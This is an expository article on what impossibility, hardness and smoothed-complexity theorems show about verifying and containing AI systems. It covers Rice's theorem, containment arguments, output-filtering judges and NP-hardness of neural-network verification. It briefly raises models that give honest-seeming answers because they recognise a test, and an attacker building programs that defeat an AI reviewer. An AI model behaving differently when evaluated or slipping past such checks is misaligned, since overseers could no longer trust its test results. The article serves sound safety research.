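# What impossibility, hardness and smoothed-complexity theorems can establish about AI systems

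## What kinds of theorem can say something about an AI system?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a stated kind can carry out a stated task. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved the most famous ones in the 1930s, about arithmetic and computer programs. A hardness theorem is weaker. It shows that a task can be done, but that every method needs an impractical amount of time or memory on at least some inputs, and it usually relies on an unproved assumption. Smoothed analysis, which dates from 2001, lies between worst-case and average-case analysis. It measures the time or memory a method needs after small random noise is added to its inputs.

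AI systems are computer programs, so all these kinds of theorem can apply to them. Researchers have used them to argue that no checker can certify every AI system, and that searching a neural network for dangerous inputs is intractable. A smaller body of work uses the same mathematics for positive results, such as conditions under which a weak judge can oversee a much stronger AI. Mario Brcic and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed many of the negative results.

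### Why look for proofs

People learn most of what they know about AI systems by trying things out. Adam Shimi, who has studied how alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) produces knowledge, argued that this is difficult for systems nobody has built yet. He compared the researcher's task to curing a disease before it has appeared, with no patients to examine and no way to test a drug. Scientists check their ideas against observations, and engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it. Researchers can't observe a future AI, and if it is dangerous enough, they may not get a second attempt. Without dismissing experiments, Shimi wanted researchers to borrow from other fields as well, including theoretical computer science, and compared several of its results to well-known alignment arguments.

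His argument has lost some force now that people can test very capable systems, though it still holds for their successors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a worry that applies even to systems people can test. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he describes recent progress in the field as almost entirely empirical, and fears that ideas which work only empirically will stop working when people face a superintelligence. He points out that any model a reputable company releases will already have claimed in testing to be helpful and honest. The testers cannot tell from this whether it will act the same way after release or whether it gave those answers because it recognised a test. Theorems about how a model behaves on prompts unlike its training data would help, but there are hardly any. Aaronson acknowledges that theory has not delivered much yet. After a few years on the subject, he has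 a collection of separate problems where it helped, or plausibly could, but no systematic answer.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a more practical motive. It argues that if an approach is inefficient even among ideal, capable agents, people should avoid it in practice, where agents malfunction or fail to cooperate. This inference holds only to the extent that the ideal case is easier than the practical one. Idealisation removes obstacles, but it can also remove helpful structure. For example, a theorem about agents with arbitrary preferences covers far stranger cases than engineers encounter, and a method that fails on those may work well on ordinary ones.

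### Running time and the main classes of problem

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow. Its running time is the number of basic steps it takes, as a function of the length of the input. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² small multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. The work grows much faster if you test whether a number is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 up to its square root. A 20-digit number needs up to ten billion divisions, which take ten seconds at a billion per second. A 40-digit number needs up to 10²⁰ divisions, which take about three thousand years at the same speed.

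An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as n². P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. In 2002, three researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur showed that testing whether a number is prime is in P by finding such an algorithm (*The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science*, MIT Technology Review, 2021). The slowness of trial division had not shown that the problem was hard, because a proof of hardness has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

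NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A completed Sudoku grid is such a proof. The travelling salesman problem, deciding whether a round trip through a list of places fits within a given distance, is also in NP. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 map units long, and anyone with the data could confirm the length by adding up the legs. Showing that no trip was shorter took until May 2004. The full computation used the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*.

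The question that took those extra months, "is every trip at least 855,597 units long?", belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs. One shorter trip would have proved the answer was no, whereas a proof of yes has to account for every trip. Many safety questions have the same form. For example, a single bad input proves that the answer to "Does the network behave acceptably on every input?" is no.

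Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP. No one yet knows whether P and NP are the same class. Most experts think they differ, and Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%.

Nobody can yet prove outright that an NP problem is hard, so theorists compare problems by reduction, which turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another so that solving the second solves the first. Suppose a program can find a hundred people who all know one another in any record of who knows whom. The same program can find a hundred people who are all strangers if "knows" and "does not know" are first swapped throughout the record. So if finding the strangers is hard, finding the acquaintances must be hard too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore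 give one for every problem in NP, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. The usual starting point for proofs of NP-hardness is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false meets all the conditions at once.

PSPACE allows a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given Reversi position on a board of any size. It is in PSPACE because a program can work through the lines of play one after another, reusing the same memory for each.

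BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. For example, an algorithm can test whether two long algebraic formulas always agree by substituting random numbers, because formulas that differ will almost certainly give different values. The chance of error comes from the algorithm's own coin flips and must be small for every input. Repeated runs can make it arbitrarily small.

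Undecidable problems lie beyond all these classes. No single program answers such a problem correctly for every input, however long it runs. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop when started on a given input.

### "For every input" and "on average"

A statement about running time also needs a rule for combining the running times on different inputs. Three rules are common, and they differ in where the phrases "for every input" and "on average" appear.

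| Analysis | What a good result promises |
|---|---|
| Worst-case | For every input, the cost is low |
| Average-case | On average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the cost is low |
| Smoothed | For every input, the cost is low on average over small random changes to that input |

A toy example with 1,000 inputs arranged in a circle shows how worst-case, average-case and smoothed analysis differ. Ten of the inputs take a million steps each, and the other 990 take one step. The worst-case running time is a million steps, and the average, if all inputs are equally likely, is about 10,001. Neither figure depends on where the ten slow inputs sit, but the smoothed running time does. Suppose noise replaces the chosen input with a random member of the block of 100 inputs around it. If the slow inputs are evenly spaced, every block contains exactly one of them, and the smoothed running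 time is also about 10,001 steps. If they are side by side, some block contains all ten, and the smoothed running time rises to about 100,001 steps.

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the idea in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice even though specially constructed inputs make it take exponential time. The simplex method is a standard algorithm for finding the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Smoothed analysis becomes worst-case analysis when the noise is zero, and average-case analysis when the noise is large enough to swamp the original input. Spielman and Teng also show why a good average-case bound does not guarantee a good smoothed bound. When the noise is small, the neighbourhood of any one input holds an exponentially small share of the probability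 in an average-case analysis, so an algorithm could perform terribly throughout that neighbourhood with almost no effect on the average.

Another weakness of average-case results, according to *Smoothed Complexity Theory* (2012), is that random inputs often have very special properties that real ones lack. A random string of letters, for example, is a poor stand-in for a prompt. *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (2026) adds that the result may depend mainly on which distribution the analyst picked. Smoothed analysis does not rely on a single distribution, and it has explained why many methods besides simplex work well. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) gives the example of 2-opt, which improves a travelling salesman's route by repeated small changes. It can need exponentially many steps in the worst case but has polynomial smoothed complexity. However,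 smoothed analysis assumes that inputs contain noise. An attacker who can type an exact prompt does not have to add any, so worst-case analysis is the relevant kind for such an attacker.

### Where an impossibility comes from

Some tasks are impossible for logical reasons. For example, no program can decide in every case whether a given program will stop, however fast the hardware. Avoiding this limit requires asking a narrower question.

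Other limits are computational. A 600-digit product of two large primes determines its factors, and trial division would eventually find them, but it would take far too long. A better algorithm may help, or a hint from someone who already knows the answer. Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that philosophers should pay far more attention to this distinction between what is computable and what is computable in reasonable time. He writes that, to people in the field, Gödel and Turing may look in retrospect like "just a warmup". He claims only that complexity theory offers useful perspectives on philosophical problems, not that it dissolves them.

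An impossibility can also be informational, meaning that the data fit more than one answer. Someone who knows only that a coin came up heads 50 times in 100 tosses cannot work out the result of the seventh toss without more data, however powerful their computer is.

A computational limit is easily mistaken for an informational one. Aaronson describes a question about trained models where this difference matters. The finished weights of a neural network (the numbers that training has set) may contain all the information needed to determine some property of the network, while computing that property is quick only for someone who also has the training data.

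### Reading a theorem in five parts

Every theorem about AI systems specifies five things: the class of systems it covers, the property in question, the access and resources of whoever has to decide whether a system has that property, the standard of success, and the assumptions. A headline like "verifying neural networks is intractable" mentions perhaps two of them. It might be based on a theorem, cited by Aaronson, that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. Let the inputs be strings of zeros and ones, and let an output of 1 stand for some harmful action.

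| What the theorem fixes | In the example |
|---|---|
| Class of systems | All neural networks, with any number of units and inputs |
| Property | No input makes the network output 1 |
| Access and resources | The checker sees all the weights and has polynomial time |
| Standard of success | A correct yes or no for every network |
| Assumptions | P differs from NP |

The result depends on each of these. If the class contains only networks with a single unit, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, the check is trivial. The checker sets each input with a positive weight to 1 and the rest to 0, and if that combination doesn't pass the threshold, no other will. If the networks are complicated but have only 20 inputs, a checker can run all 1,048,576 combinations.

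The theorem applies to the class as a whole and does not establish how hard any particular network is to check. Engineers may well be able to check the network they are working on, especially if they designed it with checking in mind. Widening the class therefore affects impossibility theorems and guarantees differently. To prove that no checker works for the whole class, it is enough that the class contains some difficult members, so a wider class makes the proof easier but the result less informative about networks that people use. A guarantee must hold for every member, which makes it harder to prove for a wider class but also more valuable.

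Changing the property can also remove the difficulty. For example, we can find out whether the network outputs 1 on one particular input by running it once. A more fundamental problem is that theorems apply only to mathematically defined properties, and real networks have no unit labelled "harm". Aaronson wonders how anyone would formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and suspects that this is something like 90% of the problem.

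What a checker can establish depends on its time and its access to the network. With unlimited time, it can try every input, so the problem is decidable and the only obstacle is speed. If the checker can see only inputs and outputs, not the weights, it can't rule out an output of 1 until it has tried every input, because some network in the class agrees with all the answers so far and outputs 1 on an untried input. With 100 binary inputs, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, which would take some 40 trillion years to try at a billion runs a second. This argument needs no assumption about P and NP, because the checker lacks information, not just time.

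Checking is easier under a weaker standard of success. If a checker only needs to catch networks that output 1 on at least 1% of inputs, it can run 500 random inputs and will miss such a network less than 1% of the time. This test would miss a network that misbehaves only on one secret phrase. The theorem does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", though how often such a checker would give a useful answer would have to be measured by experiment.

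Readers most easily forget a theorem's assumptions, and in the autumn of 2026 theorists could no longer rely on an important one. The assumption that P differs from NP rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. For sharper results, theorists had long used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than v. Hundreds of papers start from it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. The company had checked the proof with Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer, but outside specialists had not yet reviewed it. Anthropic also published a refutation, and a month later the mathematician John Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Aaronson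 treats the refutation as settled. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) is more cautious, referring to preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

Cluster Editing is one of the problems affected by the failure of ETH. It involves adding or deleting at most k links in a network so that the network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Theorists had shown that, unless ETH fails, no algorithm solves it in time subexponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) explains that the failure of ETH reopened the question without answering it, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not automatically give faster algorithms for other problems. *Monotone Local Search* describes several problems, all requiring a connected solution, for which a natural translation into 3-SAT uses so many variables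 that the speed-up disappears. Cluster Editing also remains NP-hard, since that result never depended on ETH. Likewise, checking a neural network is still NP-hard, but the stronger claim that it takes time exponential in the number of inputs relied on ETH and no longer has a proof.

The new algorithms also show that a theorem about how running time grows may not give a usable program. For one family of them, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number more than 1,800 digits long. Hardness theorems need the same caution, because even if no polynomial-time checker exists for all networks, some checker may still be fast enough at every size anyone will build.

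Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, feels that a proof that P differs from NP is "not far". Checking networks is NP-hard with or without such a proof, but the proof would establish, without any assumption, that no polynomial-time checker handles all networks. Conditional results about AI also often rest on the security of ciphers, where the outlook is less settled. Aaronson expects some forthcoming algorithms to break cryptosystems in current use. If they broke the cipher behind a proof that a network can hide some behaviour from every fast inspector, that proof would lose its support.

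## Does undecidability rule out knowing that an AI system is safe?

Undecidability results don't depend on any unproved assumption. They would still hold if P turned out to equal NP or if every cipher could be broken. This helps explain why people who argue that AI safety is impossible often start from them.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program ever stops on that input. If such a program, H, existed, we could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist as described.

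In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result beyond stopping by proving that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never prints a password" is such a property. "Is under a thousand lines long" is not semantic, because it concerns the program's text, and anyone can check it by counting the lines.

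The proof turns a checker for any such property into a solution to the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives it in a few lines. Take "never prints a password" as the property. A program that runs forever without printing anything has it, and some other program, Q, lacks it. Someone who wants to know whether program T stops on input I can write a new program with two steps:

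1. Run T on I and throw away the result.
2. Run Q on whatever input the user typed.

If T never stops, the new program never reaches the second step and prints no password. If T stops, the new program behaves exactly like Q, so it prints a password on some input. A correct password checker would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. The construction works for any non-trivial semantic property, because it only needs a Q that differs in that property from a program that runs forever.

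### A checker for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; first preprint 2016) applied this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any human. It split containment into two functions, called Harm and Control. Harm determines whether running a program R on an input D will harm people, and Control blocks the run if so and allows it otherwise.

They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T (Turing's simplified model of a computer) and an input I, runs T on I, and then carries out a harmful routine. Running T can't hurt anyone, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T stops on I, so a program that computed Harm correctly in every case would solve the halting problem.

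Alfonseca and colleagues extend this argument to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input (the state of the world) may encode any program, and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that no procedure can contain it. They also cite Rice's theorem to argue that we may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

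The Max Planck Society, where co-author Iyad Rahwan directed a research centre, titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The text of the release makes a much narrower claim, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would harm the world. Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts that the paper has a mathematical argument but denies that the argument rules out practical work on the foundations of safety.

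### A proof about one program

The theorem supports only the narrower claim that no single procedure gives the right answer for all programs and inputs. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, anyone who reads a program that ignores its input and prints "no" can certify that it will never print a password. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the more useful example of a sorting algorithm, which programmers accept because they can prove that it puts every possible list in order. The proof covers infinitely many lists without anyone running the program on them. So Alfonseca and colleagues are wrong to suppose that a harm checker must simulate the program it checks.

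Undecidability does not apply to a single yes-or-no question, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. The difficulty is knowing which, and Gödel's theorems give a better argument for impossibility here. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that the safety of a particular system could be among them. For example, a program could search through all proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics and do something harmful if it ever finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's second theorem those axioms can't prove that it is. Some safe programs therefore can't be proved safe from these axioms, but engineers don't have to use such programs.

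Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that engineers can stick to programs they can verify. They accept that formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification) works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains. They reject it for superintelligence because a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, and would take in the state of the world. However, a program that just prints "no" can be written in the same language without using most of what the language allows.

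The assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program has the same weakness, because an AI that could run any program need not run every program it receives. If a machine does carry out whatever its input describes, no procedure can sort all its inputs into harmful and harmless ones, which limits how well anyone can filter its instructions. An ordinary laptop with enough storage can also run any program, yet it is quite predictable while it is displaying the time. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar mistake when it infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

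Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to argue that this is little comfort. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. The champion with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and one six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. They argue that if programs this small are so hard to predict, a superintelligence must be harder. When they wrote in 2016, nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stopped. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them in 2024, even though no algorithm handles machines of every size. Busy beavers do show that a short program can be very hard to analyse, but they are extreme by definition, and people who want a verifiable system would look for one that is easy to analyse.

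Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove in general that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence extends to a superintelligence, and they say that computability theory can't settle whether it does. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites their theorem to support his claim that alignment is unsolvable, but he concedes that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

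### Checkers that reject some safe programs

Even a general-purpose checker is possible if it may reject safe programs. Programmers use one such checker, the type checker, every day. It looks for places where a program might mix up kinds of data, for example by adding a number to a word. Many type checkers would reject a program with the instruction "if 1 equals 2, add 5 to 'cat'", although the addition would never happen. But the programs that pass are free of the errors the type checker is designed to exclude.

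In the terms used for verifiers, such a checker is sound but not complete. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is sound and complete and always gives an answer. It also implies that a sound checker that always answers rejects infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, someone could add them to the checker as a list of exceptions, which would make it complete as well. We can't tell from the theorem whether people want any of the rejected programs. Often a programmer can rewrite a rejected program so that it passes, for example by deleting the pointless instruction about the cat.

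Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy blocks it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocked everything, or one that allowed only programs with a proof of safety, would prevent all harm but fail this definition because it would also block some harmless programs. They prove that containment without false alarms is impossible. False alarms may be a serious problem, since a checker that rejected every useful AI system would be worthless, but their number depends on the checker and on how people design the systems.

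### Which AI systems does the theorem cover?

Agarwal applies Rice's theorem to alignment. She supposes that some mathematically defined measure gives every AI system an alignment score between 0 and 1, and calls a system aligned if its score reaches a set threshold. The score must depend only on the system's outputs, which makes alignment a semantic property. The property is also non-trivial, because her measure counts a system that always outputs 1 as fully aligned and one that always outputs 0 as fully misaligned. It follows that no algorithm, however much time it has, can correctly classify every system in a Turing-complete class as aligned or misaligned.

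Theorists have shown that some idealised transformers (the kind of neural network behind language models) are Turing-complete. Agarwal states that the models people use are not, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and store numbers with finite precision. For those models she relies instead on the NP-hardness of checking a network.

According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), ReLU networks only four units wide become Turing-complete when a program keeps feeding their output back in as input. This requires exact numbers, because four numbers of limited precision can take only finitely many values. But if the network runs just once, deciding whether some permitted input leads to a given set of outputs is NP-complete, and therefore decidable. Many AI agents now work in loops, writing files and running code. With unlimited storage, such an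 agent would be Turing-complete even though the model inside it is not. Real storage is limited, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the agent either, but a checker has to deal with far more possible states than for one pass through the model.

### Machines that are finite or built to halt

A computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ different states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop for ever. So the halting problem is decidable for any such machine. A checker can simulate the machine and count its steps using only about twice the machine's memory, but the simulation can take far too long. A machine with just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, so checking it at a billion steps a second could take more than 10⁷³ years.

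Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no checker can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and propose building systems that always halt. A standard neural network already does, because it has a finite number of layers and each performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is L bits long, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether it is acceptable. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a network, though Melo and colleagues admit that this check is intractable.

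They also propose an easier method, in which the system runs the judge on each output as it is produced and replaces any output that fails with a harmless default. The combined system then never emits anything the judge would reject, and nobody has to analyse the network.

Guaranteed halting matters less here than the title suggests, because it does not by itself make safety decidable. For any Turing machine T and input I, consider a program that, on input n, runs T on I for n steps and prints a password if T has stopped by then, and otherwise prints "no". This program stops on every input, but it prints a password for some n exactly when T stops on I. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every program of this kind, whether it is safe on every input, since that would solve the halting problem. The exhaustive check is possible because the input length is fixed, and the filter works because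 it examines only the outputs the system actually produces.

The filter's guarantee is also only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. They require the judge to accept at least one output for every input. This may be hard to arrange for an autopilot, because doing nothing can be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing. They would also like to build large systems from parts with proven properties. This works for halting, because a finite sequence of steps that all finish will also finish. It can fail for harmlessness, because two programs might each reveal a different half of a door code, and each half is useless alone. The builder must therefore also prove that combining the parts preserves the property.

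Gumbau Mezquita replies that the difficulty remains even when systems are finite. He grants that exhaustive search can, in principle, certify a system on one fixed finite structure, such as a particular computer in a particular environment. But he argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee that covers whatever hardware and environment it ends up with. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete run of the program as a finite grid of time steps and memory cells. Some finite grid fits the description exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could decide such statements would solve the halting problem.

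His second argument is that checking the fixed structure itself can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. He illustrates this with chess. Because the ordinary game has finitely many positions, about 10⁴⁴, a perfect player could in principle be computed, but there are too many positions to work through.

The counter-reply successfully rebuts the idea that finiteness makes checking easy, though Melo and colleagues never claimed this. Its hardness result covers the whole family of specifications that a certain powerful logic can express and, like other hardness results, doesn't show that any particular system is hard to check. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that not every specification is intractable. He also claims that, if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications can't be checked in less than exponential time.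 This doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time checking.

He uses Rice's theorem again for self-modification, which he treats as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that for many such rules, no algorithm can tell, for every starting program, whether the next step preserves its safety status. From this he concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

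A small example shows that this is too strong. Call a program safe if, on input 0, it prints a number other than 7, and let each modification add 2 to whatever the program prints. This rule meets all the conditions of his theorem. A program that starts by printing 5 becomes unsafe after one modification. One that starts by printing 0 keeps changing forever but prints only even numbers, so it is always safe. Here too, we can prove something about one starting program even though no procedure works for all of them. Gumbau Mezquita notes that engineers can escape the theorem by limiting the modifications a system may make, though this also reduces its ability to improve itself.

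### When the checker is itself an AI

People may want to leave the checking to a capable AI instead of a fixed algorithm. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit on such a system that depends on three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
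- A system has human-level reasoning if it can solve, with some probability above zero, every problem instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They show that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In their main example the AI, called A, has to decide whether a given program is "well-behaved", meaning that it stops on every input. They construct a program that A can't handle and name it Gödel_program. Its input consists of a program P and a supposed record of A's step-by-step work on P. It proceeds as follows:

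1. If the record does not match a run that A could really have made on P, stop.
2. If the record does not end with the verdict "well-behaved", stop.
3. Otherwise, run P on this same input (P together with the record), and then output something different from what P outputs.

Suppose A is accurate. The first two steps of Gödel_program always finish. It reaches the third only if A has declared P well-behaved, in which case P stops. So Gödel_program stops on every input, and anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove it.

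Yet A can never output "well-behaved" for Gödel_program. If some run of A did, Gödel_program could be given its own text and the record of that run as input. It would then reach the third step, run itself on that same input, and output something different from its own output, which is impossible. A can't output "not well-behaved" either, because that would be false. People who trust A can therefore determine that Gödel_program is well-behaved, even though A must abstain.

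Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that may enter harmful states, provided that A always stops and does not enter such states itself. They also extend it to finite computations, so the argument still applies to finite hardware. For any time limit, there is a program with a short proof that it won't stop within the limit, but A must run for nearly that long before it can report this. Letting A give probabilities doesn't help much either. If these must lie within 0.25 of the truth, there is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 and on which A always abstains.

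These results don't make an accurate checker unsafe to rely on, but it will fail to give some approvals that would be correct, as a type checker does. Retraining A to recognise its own Gödel_program doesn't solve the problem permanently, because the new system has its own Gödel_program.

A critic would most naturally relax the definition of human-level reasoning, because people fail it too. Suppose a program gives Alice one minute to say "this program will stop". If she says it, the program loops for ever, and otherwise it stops. Bob, who trusts Alice never to say anything false, can prove that the program will stop, but Alice can't say so without making it false. By the strict definition she falls short of human-level reasoning, though she may be better than Bob at everything else. The theorem shows that an outside observer can solve a problem that the reasoner can't, and that observer could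 be another AI. A more forgiving definition would require a system to match humans only on problems that don't refer to the system itself.

Panigrahy and Sharan allow that looser definitions may be compatible with one another and still useful. They also suggest, more speculatively, that problems that refer to the AI system itself may come up in practice once AI systems are used for everything. An AI that reviews software might well have to review a program that calls the same AI. Such a program would defeat the reviewer only if its behaviour depended on the verdict in the right way. Developers of ordinary software have no reason to write it like that, though an attacker might.

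## How hard is it to verify a given neural network?

Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network that runs once on an input of fixed length, because a checker could in principle try every input. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation that verification requires. A verification problem usually specifies a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier must either prove that the condition holds throughout the region or find a counterexample in it.

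In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Each network takes in distances, angles and speeds and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or faster. Testing can't establish that the property holds, because it can only sample the possible combinations of distance, angle and speed.

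These networks consist mostly of ReLU units. Each one multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−2) is 0.

### Turning a formula into a network

Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it is both in NP and NP-hard. They used a reduction from 3-SAT, and a short version of it shows where the difficulty comes from. Take three statements, a, b and c, and a formula with three conditions, which logicians call clauses:

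1. a or b or c
2. not-a or not-b or c
3. a or not-b or not-c

The network has three inputs, also called a, b and c, which can be any numbers from 0 to 1. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so "not-a" has the value 1 − a. Each clause gets one unit, which computes ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three values). For clause 2 this is ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c), which simplifies to ReLU(a + b − c − 1). When all inputs are 0 or 1, the values in a false clause sum to 0, so its unit outputs 1, while the values in a true clause sum to at least 1, so its unit outputs 0. The outputs of the clause units then add up to the number of false clauses.

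However, the inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If they are all 0.5, the values in every clause add up to 1.5 and every clause unit outputs 0, whatever the formula. To prevent this, the network adds a penalty of min(x, 1 − x) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A ReLU unit can compute it, because min(x, 1 − x) equals x − ReLU(2x − 1). The network's output is the total of the clause units and penalties:

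| Inputs a, b, c | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these parts can be negative, so the total is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The network therefore outputs 0 on some input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. In this example, a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 satisfies it.

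If the safety condition is that the output stays above 0, a violation is a satisfying assignment. The network needs roughly one unit per clause and one per variable, so a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes a network of about 5,000 units, which a program can write down almost instantly. A polynomial-time method for finding violations would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, so finding violations is NP-hard. Certifying that there are none means showing that the formula is unsatisfiable, which is coNP-hard.

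A polynomial-time algorithm for deciding either whether a network has a violation or whether it is safe would settle both questions, because a network is safe exactly when it has no violation. An outsider who is given a violating input can confirm the violation by running the network once. But unless NP = coNP, no proof system has a short proof of safety for every safe network.

Verification is still hard if the checker is allowed some error in the output. If no assignment satisfies the formula, then rounding each number in any input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, makes some clause false. All three values in that clause round to 0, so before rounding, each equalled the amount by which rounding moved its input, which is also that input's penalty. The clause unit and these three penalties therefore add up to at least 1. So the lowest output is 0 if the formula can be satisfied and at least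 1 if it can't, and a checker that estimated the lowest output to within 0.4 would still solve 3-SAT. This argument doesn't show whether such cases stay hard under random noise.

### How simple can a hard network be?

The original proof reached the correct conclusion but contained a mistake, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) pointed out and repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. Instead of the penalty, Katz and colleagues had used a test that was supposed to accept only inputs very close to 0 or 1, but it also accepts every number in between. Setting all the inputs to 0.5 therefore meets all their requirements for any formula, so their network can't distinguish formulas that have a satisfying assignment from those that don't.

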